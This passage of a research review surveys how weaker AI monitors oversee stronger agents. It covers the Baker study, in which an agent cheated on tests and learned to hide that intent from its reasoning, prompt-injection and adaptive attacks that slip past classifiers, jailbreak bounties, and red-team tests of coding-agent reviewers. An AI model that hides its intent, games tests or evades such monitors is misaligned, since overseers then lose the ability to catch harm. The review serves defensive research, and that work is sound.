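| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
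| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the exception, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly a success.

The estimates assume that developers can use a chain of overseers, in which a weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the opponent's rating in the game is 300 points above the overseer's, a single step has a 15% chance of success. If a model of intermediate ability splits this into two steps with a gap of 50 points each, each step has a 43% chance and the whole chain has an 18% chance. The figures in the table are for the best number of steps, which may be one, so a single weak overseer would do no better than these figures.

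These figures should not be taken as forecasts for real monitors. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the results for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. Within the tested range, overseers did much better at Backdoor Code, the game closest to monitoring. Even the strongest opponents hardly won more than half of their games against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents won more often because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault if a stronger model had written it.

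In these games, a more capable opponent was better at doing harm but not at hiding it. This is encouraging for weak monitors, but the programs were short, the faults were often obvious to humans, and all the models are now old.

### Reading a stronger agent's reasoning

A weak monitor that cannot work out what an action does may still understand the agent's own account of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported a test of this during the training of a new OpenAI reasoning model. The monitor, GPT-4o, was a much weaker programmer than the agent, which was stronger than o3-mini, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models.

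The agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, and during training it found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or make the program skip them. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find the cheats with a simple text search and count how many GPT-4o had caught.

| What GPT-4o read | Program ended early | Tests skipped | Both cheats combined |
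|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

GPT-4o missed 40% of the cheats when it saw only the code, even though they were simple. It had much less to work out when it could also read the agent's reasoning, because the agent often wrote that it intended to get around the tests. GPT-4o-mini, which is even weaker, also caught some of the cheats.

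This shows that a weak monitor can understand a stronger model that openly admits to cheating, but not that it could follow the reasoning of an agent that never states its intention or states a false one. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent for reasoning that the monitor did not flag. With enough training, the agent continued to cheat but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

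In its December 2025 study, OpenAI tested a range of monitors on one agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models improved when they had more time to think. In a second comparison, with o4-mini as the agent, extra thinking improved the monitor faster when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. An operator can therefore make up for part of the capability gap by giving a weak monitor more time, but this seems to require giving it informative material, such as the agent's reasoning.

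The operator can also narrow the gap between monitor and agent by choosing a smaller agent and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI found that such an agent can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do more of its thinking without writing it down. The smaller agent needs more computing power overall and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

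### Weak and strong readers of the same reasoning

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the useful information in an agent's reasoning different monitors pick up. The agents read tool outputs containing planted instructions, reasoned about what to do, then obeyed or ignored the instructions. The monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the agent would obey.

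Even a perfect monitor cannot reliably predict what an agent will do if the agent has not yet decided. To measure this, Jia and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning off after 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the agent continue four times from the same point. If the agent obeyed all four times, it had probably decided before the cutoff. The share of continuations in which it obeyed gives an estimate of the best score any monitor could reach from that text.

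Each monitor's score is a version of the AUROC that compares only runs from the same starting point. This prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising that some planted instructions are more dangerous than others. After 30% of the reasoning in a set of banking tasks, the best possible score was about 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.50 and DeepSeek-v4-flash, with its own reasoning switched off, scored 0.53, so both did about as well as guessing.

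Across all tasks and cut-off points, these two weak monitors fell significantly short of the best possible score in 15 of 15 comparisons. Three stronger monitors (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning switched on) did so in 3 of 18. DeepSeek is in both groups, so switching on reasoning can apparently turn a weak monitor into a strong one without changing its size or training. Jia and colleagues added the stronger monitors after seeing the first results, which makes this comparison less reliable than one planned in advance.

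When the weak monitors failed, they had usually misread evidence available to them. In the banking tasks, both gave low scores halfway through the reasoning to 9 of the 33 runs in which the agent was already set on obeying the planted instruction. In 7 of those 9, the reasoning discussed the instruction. In one of the misses, the agent treated the instruction as a note from the user and wavered over whether to follow it. In that run and all four continuations, the agent redirected a payment to the attacker's account.

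Jia and colleagues reduced the weak DeepSeek monitor's shortfall in the banking tasks from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11 by asking it to predict the agent's next tool call before giving a score.

Sometimes the agent's reasoning contained no evidence of the attack. In one run, the agent concluded that the user's message was unclear, never mentioned the planted instruction, and then changed the account password as the attacker wanted. All the monitors that read only the reasoning, including the strong ones, gave this run a score near zero.

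The main agents were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so this experiment compares weak and strong monitors but does not test a weak monitor on a stronger agent. A stronger agent's reasoning could be harder or easier to follow.

### Warnings and questions

A monitor also depends on whoever receives its alert. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated the sale of a used car with a failing transmission. The seller had instructions to conceal the fault, which would cost about $6,000 to repair. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and messages and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Some of the sellers were far larger, including a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and Kimi K2.6.

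Buyers walked away from the deal more often when they had the monitor. But the weaker buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, or failed to turn the warning into a fair counter-offer. A person who receives an alert about work they don't understand could make the same mistakes. An operator with a weak monitor may do better to block the action or pass the alert to someone with the relevant expertise.

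The monitor can also question the agent. In OpenAI's study, follow-up questions such as whether the agent had done anything "sketchy" made its behaviour easier to detect. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before it answered, rather than from the answers.

*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor's questions change what an agent does next. Five agents worked on ten SHADE-Arena tasks, each with a harmful side task. The monitor could ask about actions the agent had already taken, but could not block anything. In the comparison runs, the agents got the same notice that someone might question them, but no questions came. The agents completed the side task in 46.0% of the comparison runs and in 20.7% of the runs with frequent questions. The 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 8.7 to 42.7 percentage points.

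The main monitor was Claude Opus 4.7, a strong model. Side tasks also became less common with monitors that score below the agent on a general index of ability, although this result is less certain. The questions had to be about what the agent had done, since questions from a fixed general list did not have the same effect. Continued questioning worked better than a single question.

A weak monitor may therefore prevent some harm without reaching a correct verdict. It has to detect that something needs explaining, but not judge whether the explanation is true. The effect persisted when the agents were told to hide the side task. But the researchers had assigned these goals in a prompt, and an agent might not give up its own goal so easily. A question also comes too late if the first harmful action cannot be undone. Frequent questions seemed to make agents somewhat worse at their ordinary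 work, although the estimates are imprecise.

### Six cheap monitors and Claude Opus 4.6

Ben-Levi and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests in October 2026. Their 1,037 harmful trajectories come from MonitoringBench, a collection built to be hard for monitors. Its developers took ideas for the attacks from people and other AI agents. In the trajectories, Claude Opus 4.6 does system administration while pursuing a secret side task, such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. The developers then revised the trajectories until they looked less suspicious to three monitor models, and removed all the agent's reasoning. The 620 harmless trajectories show ordinary administration work.

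The six monitor models were GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-4.1-mini, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.6-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, all much weaker than the agent. Each worked as an extract-and-evaluate monitor, which picks out the suspicious steps and then judges only those.

Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary software could make up for some of the missing ability. They wrote programs that analyse the transcript and attach short hints to its steps. The hints come from three sources:

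- A graph links steps that involve the same file, software package or outside resource, so that the monitor can connect actions that are far apart.
- Standard security scanners mark passwords, keys and sensitive changes to the system.
- GPT-4.1-mini reads only the user's request and lists what it permits. A program then compares each effect of the agent's actions with the list.

In the deleted-branches example, the list might permit removing only local branches. The hint beside the delete command would then be that the remote branches were not covered. The monitor would still have to decide how much that matters.

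The hints added little computation, increasing the length of the monitors' input by 16% to 19% and changing the length of their output by between −10% and +17%. The list of permitted actions required GPT-4.1-mini to process about 2,500 more input tokens and generate about 1,200 more output tokens per trajectory.

AUROC rose for all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4.1-mini, and by at most 0.07 for stronger ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest and up to 8 for the stronger ones. Qwen3.6-Flash had the highest recall, at 51.8%.

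Even the best monitor missed about 500 of the 1,037 attacks, and its false-positive rate was higher than most operators would accept. The capability gap may not be the only cause of this poor result. The attacks had already been adapted to get past monitors, and Ben-Levi and colleagues did not test a monitor as strong as the agent on them, so a strong monitor might also have missed many.

### What the hints repaired

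The 1,200 attacks that Claude Opus 5 sorted by type were ones these six monitors missed without hints. The table also shows how many of those attacks the same monitors caught with hints.

| Type of failure | Missed without hints | Caught with hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the attack | 621 | 149 (24%) |
| It noticed only part of the attack | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| It accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23%) |
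| It recognised the attack but gave too low a score | 272 | 86 (32%) |

With hints, monitors caught about a quarter of the attacks they had previously missed, with little difference between the types. They also failed to notice attacks much less often, and the stronger monitors noticed almost every attack. Many of the previously unnoticed attacks were still missed, but they now fell into the last two rows because the monitor identified the harmful action and then treated it as justified or gave it too low a score.

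Ben-Levi and colleagues knew which step was harmful in 974 of the attacks, so they could check how often the first stage had passed that step on to the judge.

| Monitor | Harmful step passed on, without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 98.6% |
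| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.3% | 97.2% |

The three weakest finders improved a lot. The other three had little room to improve because they already passed on the harmful step in more than 90% of attacks. With hints, Qwen3.6-Flash passed on the harmful step in 96.9% of attacks but caught only 51.8%. So in roughly 45% of attacks, the judge received the harmful step, usually with a hint attached, but did not score the trajectory high enough to catch the attack.

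Without hints, the first stage left out the harmful step in about 19% of attacks on average, which is too few to explain all 621 unnoticed attacks. In many of the unnoticed attacks, the judge must have read the harmful step without recognising what it did.

Some of the low scores may come from the judge's instructions, which required a score below 75 out of 100 for a harmful action unless something else, such as concealment, suggested bad intent. This rule protects honest agents that make mistakes, but it can also lower the scores of skilful attackers, who leave few signs of intent. With different instructions, the judge might have caught more attacks, though probably with more false alarms.

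### Finding the evidence or judging it

If a weak monitor's main problem is finding the evidence, an operator should improve the search, for instance with shorter transcripts or better tools. If its main problem is judging the evidence, a better search will help only a little. Ben-Levi and colleagues compared the two problems on 200 attacks and 200 harmless trajectories. They started with GPT-4.1-mini, with hints, in both the search and judgement stages, then replaced it with Qwen3.6-Flash in one stage at a time.

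| Model that finds the steps | Model that judges them | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |

Upgrading only the judge closed 84% of the AUROC gap between the weaker and the stronger monitor, while upgrading only the finder closed 21%. With GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger model, upgrading the judge closed 91%. The advantage was smaller for recall, where using GPT-5.4-mini only as the judge raised the rate from 18% to 35%, about two-thirds of the way to the 43% reached by using it in both stages.

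The comparison was somewhat unfair to the finder, because the hints already pointed to much of what it had to find. Without hints, GPT-4.1-mini left out the harmful step in a third of attacks, so a stronger finder would probably have helped more. But Ben-Levi and colleagues cite earlier work on monitors of this type that also found little benefit from a stronger finder.

The results of Jia and colleagues also suggest that weaker monitors are limited by their judgement. In one version of their test, the monitor saw the tool calls the agent made when it continued from the same point, but not the agent's reasoning, and had to decide whether the calls followed a planted instruction. GPT-5 came within 0.04 of the best possible score. GPT-4o fell short by between 0.17 and 0.38 because it could not tell the planted actions from those the user had requested. When it was told what the planted instruction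 was, it came within 0.06 of the best possible score.

A weak judge can do well if someone tells it what to check. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found the same in a much simpler setting, where an assistant looks up a customer's personal details and sometimes returns another customer's by mistake. The monitor reads one exchange and classifies it as a leak or not.

Xu first calculates how well any monitor could do. Let TV be the total variation distance between harmless and harmful exchanges, which is 0 if the two look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through. For any monitor that reads a single exchange, it cannot exceed

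½ + ½ · TV

No monitor, however capable, can do better than chance when the assistant gives a plausible address that belongs to somebody else, because the total variation distance (TV) is 0. When the assistant gives a blood group instead of the address the customer asked for, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. A 20-line program achieved that score, while nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9%.

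More capable models did not do noticeably better, although a test with nine models could have detected only a large difference. An instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Six of the models also took a test in which they saw the customer's true details. They averaged 68.2% without a rule for comparing those details with the answer, and 100% with one. The task is artificial and the models are old, but the results show that a monitor can have all the evidence it needs and still not use it.

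The monitors tested so far have more trouble judging evidence than finding it. Finding evidence is a serious problem mainly for the weakest models, and ordinary software can solve much of it. An operator with a limited budget should therefore use the strongest trusted model as the judge. Distillation from a stronger teacher model may improve the judge further, if the operator trusts the teacher.

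If even the strongest trusted model is much weaker than the agent, the operator can replace part of the judgement with specific rules. A monitor can then flag an attempt to send data to an unknown address that the user's request did not permit, whatever the agent's reason. Such rules work for harm that somebody has anticipated and can describe as a breach of permission. They would not have helped with the benchmark, because the agent had a legitimate reason to remove duplicates and the harm came from which copies it kept.

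## How monitors hold up against deliberate attack

Most tests of monitors use attacks written in advance. A real opponent can try an attack, see whether the monitor blocks it, and change it until something works. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of the attacks in a fixed test. If an opponent makes 20 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The opponent can then reuse the successful attack, so the 5% miss rate understates the risk.

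*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences against prompt injection, two of which are small classifiers that scan text before the agent reads it. With a small Qwen3 model as the agent, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed in advance, and 41.8% when a program could revise them based on the agent's responses. Part of the gap may come from how the cases were chosen, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

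*AutoDojo* (2026), which covers ten defences and five models, also finds that fixed benchmarks often overestimate protection. It cites many early defences for image classifiers that failed once attackers adapted to them. A later study broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks, so even an adaptive test can be too weak.

An attack may also fail because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026) presents another defence against prompt injection. An automated adaptive attack made no progress against most of the tested systems, but the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

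### Users, planted text and the agent itself

An outside attacker may use the service directly, for example to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. The attacker sees every refusal and can try again as often as time, money and the provider allow.

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or file usually can't see what happens in the victim's session, but can practise on a copy of the same agent. The attack succeeds only if the agent obeys the instructions and the monitor allows the resulting action.

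An agent that works against its monitor writes the commands the monitor judges, but in ordinary use it gets little practice at getting past it. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, and according to OpenAI, the reviewer in Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. In the example above, limiting the agent to three attempts would reduce its chance of success from 64% to 14%. A developer who rewards an agent in training for avoiding the monitor's flags removes this protection, because the agent can practise throughout its training.

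A defence against one of these opponents may not work against another. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that the Codex reviewer does not protect against scheming.

Ferrao and Kumar found that low-cost monitors, including both Gleipnir models, perform far worse than the strongest model they tested on attacks built to evade monitors. The strongest model missed nearly half of these attacks. The training that raised the 4B model's pAUROC@20 by 0.152 on ordinary benchmarks raised it by only 0.016 on these attacks. Gleipnir's training data contains no attacks designed to evade a monitor, and Ferrao and Kumar suggest adding some.

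### Training on attacks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had already done this for chatbots at Anthropic. They started with written rules about what is forbidden and allowed. A language model generated examples of both, and programs varied the examples by rewording them, translating them and adding known attack techniques. A model also generated new attacks. The researchers then trained one classifier for users' prompts and one for the chatbot's answers, and included harmless text in the training data to limit false alarms. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

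In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype chatbot guarded by classifiers, with up to $15,000 offered for an attack that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version refused over 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

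These two results come from different versions and different kinds of test. The prototype's attackers could adapt, while the 95% comes from a fixed test set. The difference matters because people could still find attacks that worked on a later version. They found 13 serious ones in 695,000 attempts, and four of these worked on all eight questions in that test.

Anthropic's successor system, which combines a probe with a trained Claude Haiku 4.5, did better. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts produced one serious attack, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. At the older version's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, so the improvement is plausible but could still be luck.

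The previous system, which used a small text classifier instead of the probe, also went through the bounty programme without anyone finding an attack that worked on every question. Experts outside the programme later found such attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Red-teaming can therefore show that an attack is hard to find, but it can't show that none exists.

These classifiers judge conversations, whereas an agent monitor judges actions, but resistance to attack can carry over from one to the other. Martin and Roger found this when they added examples of misleading text to their cyber-misuse training data. Training without these examples worked nearly as well when the learning rate was well chosen, but including them made the model robust over a wider range of learning rates. An operator may therefore get some protection from data about another subject, although this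 test used a familiar kind of attack in a new setting, not a new kind of attack.

Variety in the training attacks probably matters more than their number. He et al. argue that an attacker model rewarded only for success will repeat whatever works, and that training on those attacks prepares the defender for little else. They therefore also rewarded their attacker for using strategies unlike its earlier ones. They trained the agent to reason, after each tool output, about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% against one small model and 3.75% against the other, and none reached 10%.

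OpenAI uses a similar idea at a larger scale in *GPT-Red* (2026), training an attacker and a defender against each other so that the training examples get harder as the attacker improves. The paper still describes robustness as "far from solved". Both projects train agents to resist planted instructions, but developers could use such attacks to train monitors too.

### Hiding text from the monitor

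He and colleagues base their defence on the user's request because an attacker cannot change it, however many ways they reword a planted instruction. Auto mode applies the same principle more strictly by withholding tool outputs and the agent's own messages from its classifier, so neither can mislead it directly.

Anthropic argues that little is lost by hiding tool outputs from the classifier, because sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong no matter which file suggested it. A separate probe scans the tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text. To succeed, a planted instruction must get past the probe, get the agent to follow it, and lead to an action that the classifier labels safe without seeing the instruction.

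But the restricted view also hides evidence from the classifier, such as where the agent got a job ID. The classifier can judge the contents of a script that the agent writes and then runs, but not those of a file whose text never appears in the agent's tool calls. The restricted view also causes a problem when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The classifier watching the second agent sees the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so the whole task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of that agent's actions and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

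OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, whose reviewer reads tool outputs and can look up missing facts itself. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic prompt injections, the reviewer denied 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure was 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. So a monitor can read planted text and still resist it, at least in a fixed test. But in red-teaming, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved.

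The two companies used different cases, so these figures aren't enough to determine which view is safer. For Anthropic's chatbot, taking a wider view by judging each answer together with its question roughly halved the rate of serious attacks. Hiding text from the monitor seems most useful when the text contains persuasion the monitor doesn't need, and most harmful when it contains evidence.

### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

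A monitor can receive some evidence that comes from neither the agent nor a planted file. Anthropic used such evidence after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how the company's staff inserted harmful actions of varying severity into real coding sessions, ran existing monitoring benchmarks, and carried out attacks in live control experiments.

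Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. It also added rules about where different kinds of data may go.

Apollo retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

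The held-out test is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it had been shown. But the test used the same attacks on both versions, so it does not measure how many new ones Apollo could have found by searching for weaknesses in the new version. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates for this comparison, and a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more harmless activity too.

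### The injection tests of July 2026

Anthropic commissioned a second test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of private data or money.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without approval checks | With automatic review |
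|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero result is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The test is better evidence about the Codex reviewer, which together with its sandbox stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

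Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. If each scenario is counted only once, 0 successes out of 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence.

The test left out several things that matter in practice:

- Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not against the systems in the table. The result therefore shows how well attacks carry over to other models, not what an attacker could achieve by practising on the current ones.
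- It used its own browser connection, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.
- It tested the versions available on July 17, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The programmer Simon Willison responded the next day by asking for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he relayed the security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time (Willison, 2026).

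### Retraining a small monitor or relying on a large one

When somebody finds a new attack, an operator can retrain a small monitor on examples of it. Gleipnir 4B takes only a few hours to train, so this could be done the same day. Retraining helps only against attacks the operator knows about.

Gleipnir's weights are public, so an attacker can download the monitor and practise on it without limit or detection. This weakness comes from publishing the weights, and a large open-weight model would share it. With a private monitor, the attacker has to practise on the live service, where the operator can count the attempts and close accounts. Retraining a public monitor on private examples makes the public copy less useful to an attacker, but probably not useless, because attacks can transfer between models. The attacks that Trajectory Labs optimised against a Claude model still worked 19% of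 the time on an unguarded OpenAI model.

Larger models seem harder to mislead, though there are few direct tests. In one exploratory test, Ferrao and Kumar added the same accusation of a backdoor to both harmless and backdoored programs. Gleipnir 4B's ability to tell them apart fell close to chance, while the 27B monitor's did not. Both are specialised monitors, so specialisation doesn't explain the difference. Size may not be the only cause, however, because the 27B monitor also has a newer base model and was given more detailed instructions. Trębacz and colleagues also found that stronger models are better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted, although they did not measure this under adaptive attack.

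Ferrao and Kumar recommend their monitors as a first line of defence in front of stronger ones. A deliberate attacker then needs to fool only the small monitor. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending a stronger monitor a random sample of the actions that the small one allowed. With a 5% sample, the stronger monitor has a 40% chance of checking at least one action in an attack that needs ten harmful actions, and the attacker can't know in advance which actions it will check.

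## What can be inspected in a monitor's decision

When a monitor misses an attack or blocks harmless work, a reviewer has to find out why before the problem can be fixed. The reviewer may want four things, and no kind of monitor provides all of them well: the rule the monitor applied, the reason for the particular decision, the same result when the decision is run again, and grounds for trusting the monitor.

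| Monitor | Rule | Reason for one decision | Same result again | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prompted model, through an API | Written policy | Written, but perhaps not the real cause | Not guaranteed | Good judgement, more able to deceive |
| Large prompted model, operator's own copy | Written policy | Written, but perhaps not the real cause | Yes, under identical conditions | Good judgement, more able to deceive |
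| Small trained monitor, operator's own copy | Short instruction plus whatever training taught it | A number | Yes, under identical conditions | Weaker judgement, less able to deceive |
| Probe | Learned weights | A number | Yes, if the operator also runs the agent's model | No aims of its own, but relies on the agent's activations |

Whether a monitor's decision can be repeated depends on who holds the model's weights, not on the model's size or specialisation. An operator can keep an unchanged copy of a large open model, while some small models are available only through an API.

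### The rule

A reviewer can read a prompted monitor's policy and check whether it covers deleting branches that the user never named, but the model may not apply the policy as written. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether guard models that write out their reasoning apply the policy correctly, and whether their verdicts follow from that reasoning. Some guards described a harm and then labelled the text safe, or gave reasons to consider it harmless and then labelled it unsafe.

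A trained monitor gets part of its rule from its training examples. Ferrao and Kumar published their teacher's scores, so a reviewer can look up how the teacher judged similar cases. But the examples don't determine what the monitor will do with a case unlike any of them, as shown by the monitors that answered yes to any kind of harm.

### Whether the written reason produced the score

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

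*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so unfaithful reasons are not inevitable. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But the measurement is rough, because three ways of classifying the same explanations gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

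Which text the reviewer reads also matters. Using a keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Companies that sell access to closed models may show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that such a summary can leave out the doubts and corrections a reviewer needs.

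These models were answering exam questions rather than monitoring. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested guard models that reason before they judge a text. When a guard wrote its reasoning again several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe on the guard's activations gave an average confidence of about 0.67 that the text was harmful, both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the guard had largely decided before it wrote its reasons. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), repeating the reasoning in the same way changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images for a guard that reads both.

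A stable verdict is weak evidence by itself, because a guard that reasons well from the same facts should also reach the same conclusion each time. The probe result is stronger evidence, although an unchanged average can hide changes in individual cases. Judging an agent may also require more reasoning than judging a short text. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reasoning stage overturned most of the first stage's false alarms, though the two stages also had different instructions.

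Training may encourage a monitor to give reasons that justify a verdict it has already reached. For ConsisGuard, a teacher model received the correct verdict and wrote a rationale for it, and the guard learned from these rationales. Wang and colleagues removed rationales that didn't support the verdict, but the remaining ones could support it without having led to it.

An operator can test for this by changing an irrelevant part of the input. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare pairs of summaries, and changed only the labels showing where each summary came from. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when the models first had to write down their evidence, with quotations, and could then score only from those notes. A monitor could work the same way, but the operator would have to check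 whether false alarms increased, as they did in three of four models when Yang and colleagues required quotations.

A written reason can be useful even if it did not produce the monitor's score. Suppose a monitor blocks the branch deletion, and its written reason is that the user asked to clean up old branches but did not mention the remote copies. The reviewer can check this reason against the transcript.

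Checking a monitor's reasons takes competence, though. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security and the correct answer, and asked them to judge whether the analysis was right. One analysis blamed a memory error on null characters inside the text. All three judges accepted this explanation, which was impossible because every function involved stops at the first null character. Across analyses written by three models, the judges labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. A reviewer who asks another model to check a monitor's reasons could miss errors in the same way.

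### What a blocked agent can do with a reason

Auto mode passes the reason for its decision on to the agent. An agent that learns only that its command scored 0.9 may try another way of deleting the same branches. If it learns that the user never mentioned the remote copies, it can delete only the local ones or ask the user.

The content of a guardrail's feedback seems to matter more for finishing the task than for safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a guardrail that gives agents predictions about what their actions will do. When irrelevant text replaced the predictions, agents running on Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.46 points higher on safety but 10.49 points lower on task completion.

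A true reason can also be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for requests denied by fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so the family could bring them under the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

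Arunkumar collected explanations from 20 models for requests with more than one reason for denial. For 37% of the explanations that fully named one true reason, the person could not get approval by changing only the facts mentioned. Naming one reason is enough only if that reason shares some changeable fact with every other reason. Asking the model to list every rule that applied helped. An agent monitor should probably list them all too, because an honest agent that receives one objection at a time could reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row while trying to comply. However, a hostile agent can also use a full list to learn what to disguise.

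### Repeating a decision

Language models usually pick each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes them always pick the most likely token, but an API's output can still vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models judged the same cases repeatedly at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini's flipped 7.9% of the time.

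In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences in a model's output for the same input mainly to changes in server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of its additions. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally a different token.

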